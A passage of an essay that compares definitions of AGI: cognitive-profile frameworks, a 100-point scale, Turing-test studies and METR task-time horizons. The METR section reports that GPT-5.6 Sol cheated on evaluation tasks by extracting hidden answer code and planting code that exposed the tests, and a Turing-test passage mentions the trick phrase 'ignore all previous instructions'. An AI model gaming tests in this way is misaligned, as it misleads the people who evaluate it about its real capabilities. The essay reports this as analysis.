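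DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues), which divides general intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. To evaluate a system, testers would give it and a group of people the same wide range of private tasks for each faculty, under the same conditions, and calculate the percentage of people it outperforms on that faculty. The result would be a profile of ten percentages rather than a single score or level.

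The comparison group would be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. This is a lower standard than in the 2023 framework, which uses skilled adults. A system that writes better programs than 80% of high-school graduates, few of whom can program, may still be worse than the median programmer.

The standard is high in another respect. Burnell and colleagues argue that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. If "lags behind" means "scores below the median", most people also lag in at least one faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2 to the power of 10) would be above the median in all of them. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the actual share is larger, but it would reach half only if the same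 people made up the top half for every faculty. A machine at or above the human median in all ten faculties would therefore have more even abilities than most of the humans in the sample.

Burnell and colleagues drew profiles of hypothetical systems and placed no real model on their scale. They judged existing tests insufficient, with large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) reported in *Measuring progress toward AGI* that Google had announced a public competition to build some of the missing tests. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the research firm Forrester applied its own definition from August 2025, which requires software to pursue goals autonomously and learn new skills. The last word of the title resembles the name of level 2, but Forrester was not measuring percentiles of skilled adults.

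### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and scores real models against that definition. Gary Marcus, who questioned Huang's announcement in 2026, is one of the paper's 33 authors.

To make their definition measurable, Hendrycks and colleagues start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental tests people tend to do well or badly on together. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and these into many narrow ones. The definition leaves out physical abilities and uses ten broad domains, each worth 10 points divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for understanding what other people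 believe, and 1 each for planning and for working out unstated rules from feedback. A total of 100 points counts as AGI.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
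| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics, including calculus, but zero for storing new memories. The storage tests include recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day or the main conflict in a film watched the previous weekend. GPT-5 also scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding invented facts, which is tested as part of memory retrieval.

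The definition and the score are not quite equivalent. The definition only requires a system to match a well-educated adult, but Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 points represent someone who has mastered everything tested, not simply someone with a college degree. Many well-educated adults can't solve an integral or pick out the wrong note in a tune. If a typical one scored 85, a system that scored 85 in the same way would meet the definition as worded but fall 15 points short of AGI. Burnell and colleagues cite this work among existing efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance, and without such comparisons nobody can say where between 57 and 100 a real well-educated adult would score.

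*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition also does not state whether performing well when prompted is enough. The paper still concludes that the 2025 systems fail, because the definition requires them to match a well-educated adult across the whole profile and their abilities are too uneven.

On their project site, Hendrycks and colleagues list scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still takes its figures for a frontier model from the same table. Newer models would presumably do better. GPT-5 lost 3 points for reasoning, all on induction and adapting to feedback, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that Astra would lose fewer. Some evidence suggests that later systems remain uneven. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated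 eight abilities for several systems, and two Gemini 3 models were the strongest overall. The order of strengths was largely the same across systems, with factual memory, language and social cognition near the top and planning and object permanence (keeping track of things out of sight) near the bottom. However, a system's weakest ability may still be better than a person's, and these results do not convert into points on the 100-point scale.

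The 10 points for memory storage might depend less on progress than on what testers allow. Many systems make up for their lack of memory by keeping a long record of the conversation in view or by searching stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide a real weakness, because they are expensive and fail when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system with its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. They admit that this raises problems, since looking up a historical date shows that a system can search, not that it can remember. A product that writes notes to itself and rereads them the next day might score close to 0 for storage with one tester and close to 10 with another.

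### How the sum can change the answer

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total score can mislead. For example, a system with perfect scores in nine domains and zero in memory storage would score 90 but would be, in effect, an amnesiac. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores, and they present equal weights as only one reasonable choice. If the pass mark is 100, the weights can't affect whether a system is AGI, because losing any point fails it. The weights matter if the pass mark is lower, as it would be if it were set to match a real adult.

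Consider an invented system, scored so that 50 is what the median well-educated adult would get in each domain.

| Domain | Score |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | 95 |
| Reading and writing | 90 |
| Mathematics | 95 |
| Reasoning | 80 |
| Long-term memory | 20 |
| Vision | 40 |
| Hearing | 35 |

The system's average score is 65, well above the median adult's. It scores at least 50 in four of the seven domains, so it passes a rule that requires this in most domains but fails one that requires it in every domain.

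Now suppose someone splits long-term memory into storage, where the system scores 0, and retrieval, where it scores 40. The system hasn't changed, but there are now eight domains, and it no longer passes in most of them because it passes in only four.

| Rule | Seven domains | Eight domains |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 50 | 65: yes | 59: yes |
| At least 50 in most domains | 4 of 7: yes | 4 of 8: no |
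| At least 50 in every domain | no | no |
| Geometric mean of at least 50 | 56: yes | 0: no |

The geometric mean in the last row is the nth root of the product of the n scores. Weak domains lower it more than they lower the ordinary average, and a single zero makes it zero, which is why GPT-5's geometric mean on the real test is zero.

The split in the example also occurs in published lists. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reproduces a standard list of the theory's broad abilities, which has a single entry for long-term storage and retrieval. Hendrycks and colleagues count storage and retrieval as two domains and so give memory twice the weight. Averaging the two into a single domain would give GPT-5 55 points out of 90, or 61% instead of 57%. Whether there are good reasons to prefer one list is partly a question about values, and the answer bears on which definitions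 are admissible.

The rules also classify people differently. Under the averaging rule, brilliance in mathematics can make up for an inability to remember yesterday, which seems wrong for a general intelligence. But the "every domain" rule would exclude a blind physicist, who clearly has general intelligence. A more plausible rule might set a minimum in each domain well below the median, and perhaps exempt the senses. It would allow for the usual unevenness in people's abilities but exclude a machine that could store no new memories.

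*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) draws a more drastic conclusion from these difficulties, arguing that "human-level" is not a usable criterion for AGI, because people differ so much and there is no standard set of tasks or agreed way to combine the results. These are good reasons to think that "human-level" is vague, but not that it is useless, since a pocket calculator falls short of human level whichever people, tasks and formula one chooses.

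### The case that AGI is already here

In February 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They write in the subtitle that "The evidence is clear", and conclude that "by reasonable standards" we have generally intelligent artificial systems, in a passage that Daily Nous quotes in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*.

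Their argument begins with how we judge people. Nobody gives a colleague a definitive test of general intelligence. We credit people with it because of what they can do, and become more confident as they do harder things. Chen and colleagues apply the same method to machines with three tiers of evidence, which Erika Johnson summarises for the University of California:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
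- The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They hold that the leading language models already meet the first two tiers. Few humans reach the third, so it can't be a condition of general intelligence. They also argue that general intelligence doesn't require superintelligence or many of the qualities we associate with human thought.

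They answer the problem of uneven ability by pointing out that people are uneven too. We don't expect a physicist to match Einstein, they write, and "Human general intelligence does not require perfection; neither should AGI". This is a good reply to anyone who rejects a system because it falls short of the best human in some field, but it is less effective against the scores above. GPT-5 got 0 for memory storage because it failed at things that nearly every adult can do, such as remembering a grocery list.

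A medal at a mathematics olympiad is also weaker evidence of general intelligence in a machine than in a person. When a person wins one, we can safely infer that they can also plan a trip and remember last week, because long experience shows that people who can do the first can almost always do the others. That inference doesn't carry over to machines, since GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in storing memories. Testers therefore have to check a machine's ordinary abilities directly.

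*Nature* later published letters in reply, including Alfredo Vannacci's "AI and the human mind: only one is a black box". In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a post on the same theme, Vannacci argues that our ignorance of how human thought works in detail does not entitle us to conclude that we don't understand systems we built ourselves. On this view, Chen and colleagues were wrong to treat people and language models as comparable black boxes, to be judged by their outputs alone. Another letter, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), raises the related objection that tests of behaviour may reward pattern matching. Chen and colleagues, Morris and colleagues, and Burnell and colleagues all assume that only what a system can do matters. Both objections challenge that assumption, and so are arguments against defining AGI by ability at all. Someone who accepts such a definition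 could agree with everything Vannacci writes about how the models work and still count them as AGI.

Critics outside the journal have focused on the term "AGI". The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the Comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which may differ if "AGI" has acquired a more demanding meaning. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, argues that it has. He observes that people most often use "AGI" for a system more capable than skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, and he thinks Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of early 2026, falls short of that. Some of the model's defenders reply that it is intelligent enough and lacks only the right supporting software. Todd doubts this, and adds that we don't yet have AGI if nobody has built that software.

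Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, accepts the claim but qualifies "AGI" with two adjectives. "Jagged" means that the models match experts at some cognitive tasks and fail at others, and "operational" means that he judges them by what they do, not how they do it. Todd and Duraisamy describe much the same uneven systems but disagree about whether to call them "AGI" without an adjective.

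### The verdict in late 2026

If AGI means 100 points on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, then "AGI has arrived" is almost certainly false. A system would need full marks in every part of every domain, and GPT-5 was 43 points short in 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. The answer is less certain if a system only has to match a real well-educated adult, because nobody knows what such an adult would score. But a system with no long-term memory of its own would hardly match an adult's versatility, so the claim can probably be true only if testers count stored notes as memory.

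In the Levels of AGI framework, the natural threshold is Competent AGI, since Morris and colleagues match it to many earlier uses of the term. Whether current models reach that level depends on what "most cognitive tasks" means. If it means a bare majority of a long list that includes summarising, translating, answering factual questions and writing short programs, the best models of 2026 probably match the median skilled adult. If it means 95% of tasks, they probably don't, given how often professionals would have rejected their work in design and research. Morris and colleagues offer no benchmark to settle this, and if the ability to learn new skills is required, the answer also depends on how well the models learn them. A higher threshold would only make "yes" harder to reach, because any Expert AGI is also a Competent AGI.

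By the expert-tier standard of Chen and colleagues, "AGI has arrived" is true, and was already true in February. If the models of that time met the standard, so does Astra, as long as it is at least as capable in every respect that counts. The weak point is "competent practical reasoning", which is much harder to verify than an olympiad medal. Epoch found that a manager would have sent back all of Astra's work, which gives some reason to doubt that Astra has this ability.

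## Definitions by passing for human

Chen and colleagues put the Turing test on the lowest of their three tiers of evidence for general intelligence. Others treat it as the standard for human-level intelligence, which a machine meets once nobody can tell its conversation from a person's.

### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question "Can machines think?" An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and both try to persuade the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably pick out the person. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) notes that the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky took the test as a definition of AI's goal and never thought of running it.

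The Turing test leaves a lot open as a definition. Jones and Bergen (2026) say in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that Turing suggested five minutes, but other readers think he set no limit. He did not specify whether the judges should be experts or members of the public. The pass mark also varies. The Daily Dot reported that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which made headlines in 2014, had passed a five-minute test that required only a 30% success rate. Jones and Bergen look for a rate of about 50%.

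It is also unclear whether the machine's makers may tell it whom to impersonate. In some passages Turing has both the man and the machine pretend to be women, which suggests that the rules allow playing a part.

### Five minutes, fifteen minutes and longer

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Interrogators chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. A typical conversation had eight messages, about four of them from the interrogator.

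Jones and Bergen mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. In the "no persona" prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and they supplied background such as recent news. In the "persona" prompt, they also told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included the older model GPT-4o and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

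The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa, persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% |
| LLaMa, no persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, the rate that guessing would give. ELIZA scored low, so the interrogators weren't simply guessing. With the persona, both main models passed in both groups, and interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over a real person in 73% of its games overall. Without the persona, whether the models passed the five-minute test depended on who was judging, as both failed with the undergraduates but passed with the Prolific workers.

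"Not significantly below 50%" is a lenient pass mark, because a small study can miss a real difference. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 42% of 76 games with the Prolific workers, a shortfall from 50% that could be due to chance. At the same rate over 760 games, it would clearly have failed.

Jones and Bergen then ran a fifteen-minute version with 205 participants from Prolific. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, compared with 56% for LLaMa and 17% for ELIZA. LLaMa had won 65% with Prolific workers at five minutes, but the drop is small enough to be due to chance.

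Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed the time limit. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They also let the model write its own role prompt, which answers the complaint that a researcher's clever prompting produced the result. In 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, so the model passed.

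This is weaker evidence about long conversations than the times suggest. Each participant both judged and answered someone else's questions, and each judge asked roughly five questions, fewer than in the fifteen-minute games. The sample was also so small that the model would still have passed the same statistical test if the judges had been right in 22 of their 33 decided verdicts.

### Stricter versions

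In 2002 the futurist Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The loser's side pays $20,000 to a charity of the winner's choice. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview a computer and three people for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. Both the people and the computer may invent life stories, so a persona is allowed. The computer must meet two conditions:

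- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, its median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three people.

The ranking matters because judges could be too willing to call a candidate human. If all three decided that every candidate was human but ranked the computer last, the computer would meet the first condition and fail the second. The rules do not require expert judges, however, and leave the choice of judges to a committee.

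The bet is still open. According to a clarification on the Manifold prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, only a test that the Long Now Foundation arranges can decide the bet, so the experiments above don't count.

The forecasting website Metaculus has two questions about the arrival of AGI that combine a Turing test with other tasks. The easier one, about "weakly general AI", uses the criteria in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. A single system must be able to:

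- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest;
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms, after less than 100 hours of play.

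A public demonstration would settle the question, but so would a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system can do all four tasks. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* calls the Turing test the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. It is also difficult to check whether a system has passed, since nobody runs the Loebner Prize any more.

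Metaculus's harder question requires a two-hour test in which judges try to identify the computer by asking difficult questions, and everyone can send images and audio as well as text. The system must be able to pass "reliably", but a single demonstration is enough, according to the copy of the criteria on Longterm Wiki. It also needs general robotic abilities, so a machine indistinguishable from a human in conversation might still not count. Both questions were open in the summer of 2026. The median forecasts were the late 2020s for the easier question and the early 2030s for the harder one.

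In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" that keeps Turing's judge but does not require the computer to deceive the judge. The judge designs several days of work for a candidate, either a computer or a skilled professional, with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call centre operator and then have it take calls and respond to feedback. The computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

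Ng's test is close to the economic definitions, except that the judge keeps the tasks secret until the test begins, so developers can't prepare for them. Ng does not specify how many jobs a system must do, so one that could answer phones but not design a brochure would pass or fail depending on the judge. The test is still a proposal, and nobody appears to have run it.

### One machine, six results

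Suppose a machine converses perfectly except for an occasional slip, such as contradicting something it said earlier. On each question, an ordinary judge has a 1% chance of catching a slip and an expert has a 5% chance. Judges who catch one identify the human, and the rest guess. If the chance of catching a slip on each question is *p*, the machine's win rate after *n* questions is ½(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Jones and Bergen's interrogators asked about 4 questions in five minutes and 11 in fifteen, which would be 88 in two hours. The invented machine would then have these win rates:

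| | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judges | 48% | 45% | 21% |
| Expert judges | 41% | 28% | under 1% |

With a pass mark of 40%, the machine passes in three of the six cases. With a pass mark of 50% it always fails, because any chance of detection brings its win rate below half. Whether the machine meets the definition therefore depends on the choice of test length, judges and pass mark.

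Real models may not behave like this. Jones and Bergen found no clear sign that longer games helped the interrogators, though no game lasted more than fifteen minutes. There is better evidence that the choice of judges matters, since all six machines fooled the undergraduates less often than the Prolific workers. Jones and Bergen suggest that shared knowledge, such as where students eat lunch on campus, helped the undergraduates. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test with rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. None of these experiments had AI experts question a model for two hours. A model that passes at five minutes might fail such a test, but nobody has shown that it would.

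### Does the test only show how easily people are fooled?

Critics have long objected that passing the test isn't evidence of intelligence. *Learning to Play* (2026) argues that the test measures whether people think a computer is behaving like a person, not whether it is behaving intelligently. A program won the first Loebner contest, in 1991, partly by imitating human typing errors. ELIZA, which understands nothing, won 23% of its games against real people, slightly more than GPT-4o. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

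Defenders of the test can reply that an interrogator may ask about anything. Typing errors would not get a program through two hours of questions about physics, its childhood and the plot of a film. Ng defends Turing's original format on similar grounds, arguing that a fixed set of questions covers a narrow part of intelligence and that developers end up tuning their models to it, which they can't do for an unplanned conversation. According to *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, the organisers of the 1991 contest limited the topics because they knew that no program of the time could otherwise pass.

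This reply works better for the stricter tests than for the tests models have passed. Interrogators can ask about anything, but in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games they tested knowledge or reasoning only 12% of the time and made small talk in 61% of games. Still, seeming plausible was not enough to win, because a model had to seem more human than a real person in the same game, which ELIZA rarely managed.

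A hostile interrogator can expose a machine without showing that it is unintelligent. The most accurate interrogators in the five-minute games typed nonsense or tried tricks such as "ignore all previous instructions". A machine might also give itself away by showing too much knowledge, or because its makers trained it to admit to being an AI. Passing a long, hostile test would therefore be good evidence of broad ability, but failing one would be much weaker evidence of its absence. Ng's version avoids this problem because the computer doesn't have to hide what it is.

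Jones and Bergen suggest that the Turing test measures how humanlike a machine seems, and that intelligence is only part of this. In 1950 an interrogator might naturally have tried to expose a machine by asking it to play chess or write a poem, but now a witness seems more human when it doesn't know something.

### The verdict in late 2026

If AGI means a machine that, given a persona, can pass a five- or fifteen-minute test with ordinary judges, "AGI has arrived" is true and was true before Astra existed. GPT-4.5 met this standard, though few people would call it AGI, which is one reason to doubt that the definition is admissible. If the machine has to work out for itself how to seem human, whether it passes the five-minute test depends on the judges. The Finnish test suggests that newer models can write a good enough role for themselves when asked.

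No machine has passed the test set by the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, so "AGI has arrived" is false if AGI requires an official pass. If AGI requires only the ability to pass, nobody knows whether the sentence is true. This is mostly ignorance rather than vagueness, because the rules are fairly precise and the Long Now Foundation could find out by holding the test.

AGI has almost certainly not arrived by Ng's test if a system must succeed at whatever job the judge chooses, given Astra's failures on Epoch's tasks. It has arrived by the short tests, so these definitions disagree, whatever the result of a two-hour test would be.

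## Definitions by length of task

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo defines AGI relative to a length of time, t. A system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t for each task. The time limit applies only to the experts, whereas in a Turing test it applies to the interrogator. The machine can take as long as it needs.

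### A ladder of definitions

Each value of t gives a different definition. Ngo illustrates six of them.

| Time t | Some tasks on which a t-AGI would have to beat most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | answering trivia questions, recognising objects in pictures |
| 1 minute | answering questions about a short text or video, looking up facts |
| 1 hour | sitting exams, diagnosing patients, learning the rules of a new game |
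| 1 day | negotiating business deals, developing a new app, reviewing scientific papers |
| 1 month | founding a startup, supervising a large project, writing an operating system |
| 1 year | basically everything |

In 2023, Ngo thought that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs. He ends the scale at a year because people can almost always split longer projects into parts that don't require a grasp of the whole. A reader of his post objected that becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch takes more than a year. An AI that could do every existing job but couldn't learn a new one would still fall short of people.

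The definitions get stricter as t increases, provided that the list of tasks is fixed and experts with a day to spend do at least as well as experts with an hour. A system that beats the experts who have a day then also beats those who have an hour, so every 1-day AGI is a 1-hour AGI, but not the other way round. This penumbral connection no longer holds if the tasks change with t, as they do in Ngo's own examples, because a machine might conceivably write a good operating system but be poor at recognising objects.

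If the connection holds, only the shortest and longest admissible times matter. Suppose that every t from an hour to a year is an admissible way of making "AGI" precise. "This is AGI" is then supertrue of a 1-year AGI, superfalse of a system that isn't even a 1-hour AGI, and neither of any system in between. Showing that a 1-hour AGI is too weak to count as AGI raises the lower limit, which makes more systems definitely not AGI but does not make any system definitely AGI.

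Fixing t still leaves "most" and "beats" open, and even "a day" could mean eight hours of work or 24 hours on the clock.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses human working time to measure how hard a task is. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version, which has four steps:

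1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt software tasks. It averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 1 to near 0 as tasks get longer, to predict the agent's chance of success from the human time.
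4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half. The 80% time horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

The predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half, and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A task must also be a single coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics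 problems count as separate one-hour tasks, not as one thousand-hour task.

The choice between a 50% and an 80% success rate makes a large difference. In May 2026, METR added an estimate for Claude Mythos Preview of at least 16 hours at 50%, the limit of what it could then measure reliably with its tasks. At 80% the estimate was about 3 hours, though Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives 4. Mythos could therefore "do a day's work" if that means having an even chance of success on an eight-hour task, but not if it means succeeding four times out of five.

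Gary Marcus has objected that 50% is a low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that the graph does not address reliable performance, and he considers unreliability the main problem with these models. If Mythos's 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours and its 80% horizon 3.1 hours, the formula above would give a 95% horizon of about half an hour and a 99% horizon of about four minutes. Those last two figures extrapolate well beyond what METR has measured. METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure a 99% horizon accurately.

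### From a horizon to the arrival of AGI

METR doesn't define AGI, and it warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. Others do connect time horizons to AGI. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* treats their recent growth as evidence that AGI is near, with a median estimate of three years. The AI 2027 scenario, which a group of forecasters published in 2025, uses longer tasks as milestones. According to Naam, AI 2027 projected that AI would be doing software tasks that take people months by about now, and tasks that take more than a year by the end of 2027. These milestones are stages in a forecast about coding and don't define AGI.

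One could define AGI by combining METR's measure with Ngo's ladder and requiring a horizon of a day, a month or a year. A year is the most plausible sufficient condition, because Ngo describes a 1-year AGI as better than people at basically everything. It is harder to justify why a month should be enough but a week should not.

### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR had unusual trouble measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the tests it would have to pass. METR (2026) therefore calculated three values for the 50% horizon: 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure (METR's usual rule), 71 hours with the cheating attempts left out,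 and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* converts the last figure into nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

These figures differ partly because they use different rules for what it means to "complete" a task. We assume for now that all three rules are admissible ways of making the word precise, and that METR's estimates are exactly right. The table applies the rules to the sentence "GPT-5.6 Sol has a 50% horizon of at least this length", taking a working year as 2,000 hours and a month as a twelfth of that.

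| Length | Cheating fails | Cheating left out | Cheating succeeds | Status of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day (8 hours) | yes | yes | yes | supertrue |
| A week (40 hours) | no | yes | yes | gap |
| A month (167 hours) | no | no | yes | gap |
| A year (2,000 hours) | no | no | not known | superfalse or gap |

The three rules agree on every length up to 11.3 hours and disagree from there to 270 hours. Whether they agree on longer lengths depends on how high the highest estimate goes, and METR gave no upper limit. The figures therefore don't establish any length at which all three rules give "no".

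The case for counting cheating as success is weak, because an employer who asked for a working program would not be satisfied with one that only passed the tests by cheating. If we exclude the rule that counts cheating as success, the month and the year are both superfalse, and the gap shrinks to lengths between 11.3 and 71 hours.

Leaving out the cheating attempts is easier to defend, because it seems to show how well the model works when it follows the rules, but it may make the model look better than it is. A model may cheat mostly on tasks that it can't solve honestly, and leaving those attempts out would then remove failures. Leaving them out also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

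### Measurement error is not vagueness

METR's estimates are also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 40 hours if cheating counts as failure, and 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five working years) if cheating is left out.

Even if everyone agreed that cheating is failure, they couldn't be confident that the model's horizon was at least eight hours, because the true value might be six. METR could reduce that ignorance by running more and longer tasks. But extra tasks wouldn't show whether a stolen answer counts as completing the work, since that depends on what people mean by "complete". It would therefore be a mistake to supervalue over a confidence interval, because five hours and 40 hours are rival estimates of one quantity, not different meanings of "horizon".

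Both kinds of doubt affect the table. The sentence about a day is supertrue only if the estimates are accurate, whereas a four-hour threshold lies below both confidence intervals. METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement.

Other results were noisy too. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving little evidence of its upper limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* does not take the 12 hours literally either. The human completion times are also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered recent horizon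 estimates by up to 20%.

One complaint about the humans in METR's sample mixes the two kinds of doubt. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the sample is too small and biased, which a larger and better sample would fix. But METR's professionals also come to each task without background knowledge, as a new employee would. By Naam's account, someone who already knows the project might finish up to ten times faster, so a task that takes a newcomer eight hours could take an insider less than one. More accurate timing wouldn't settle whether "human time" means the newcomer's time or the insider's.

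### Do long software tasks show generality?

Marcus objects to reading METR's graph as a measure of general intelligence. A machine could have a time horizon of a year in software, he argues, and still be unable, for example, to watch a new two-hour film and sensibly discuss the main points of the plot.

METR agrees that its measure is limited, since the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential growth but different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

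The objection is much stronger against METR's measure than against t-AGI, because Ngo requires success on most cognitive tasks. Suppose all work falls into five fields, and a system has horizons of 16 hours in software, 4 hours in law, 1 hour in medicine, 20 minutes in design and 2 minutes in negotiation. The system reaches one hour in three fields but four hours in only two, so it is at best a 1-hour AGI, despite its 16-hour horizon in software.

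Tasks of equal length also differ in kind. In the comments on Ngo's post, a reader contrasted two month-long tasks, summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new type of laser sensor. He expected AI to manage the first soon, but thought the second would always be beyond language models, because the designer spends the month building new concepts. Ngo replied that the best summary would also require a rich understanding of the book. He agreed that AI won't become able to do all month-long tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together than people would otherwise think.

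Evidence from late 2026 supports the reader's point about kinds of work, but not his prediction about what AI will never do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A separate breakdown by type of work gives 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These tasks all come from one AI company, so success rates probably vary more across cognitive work as a whole.

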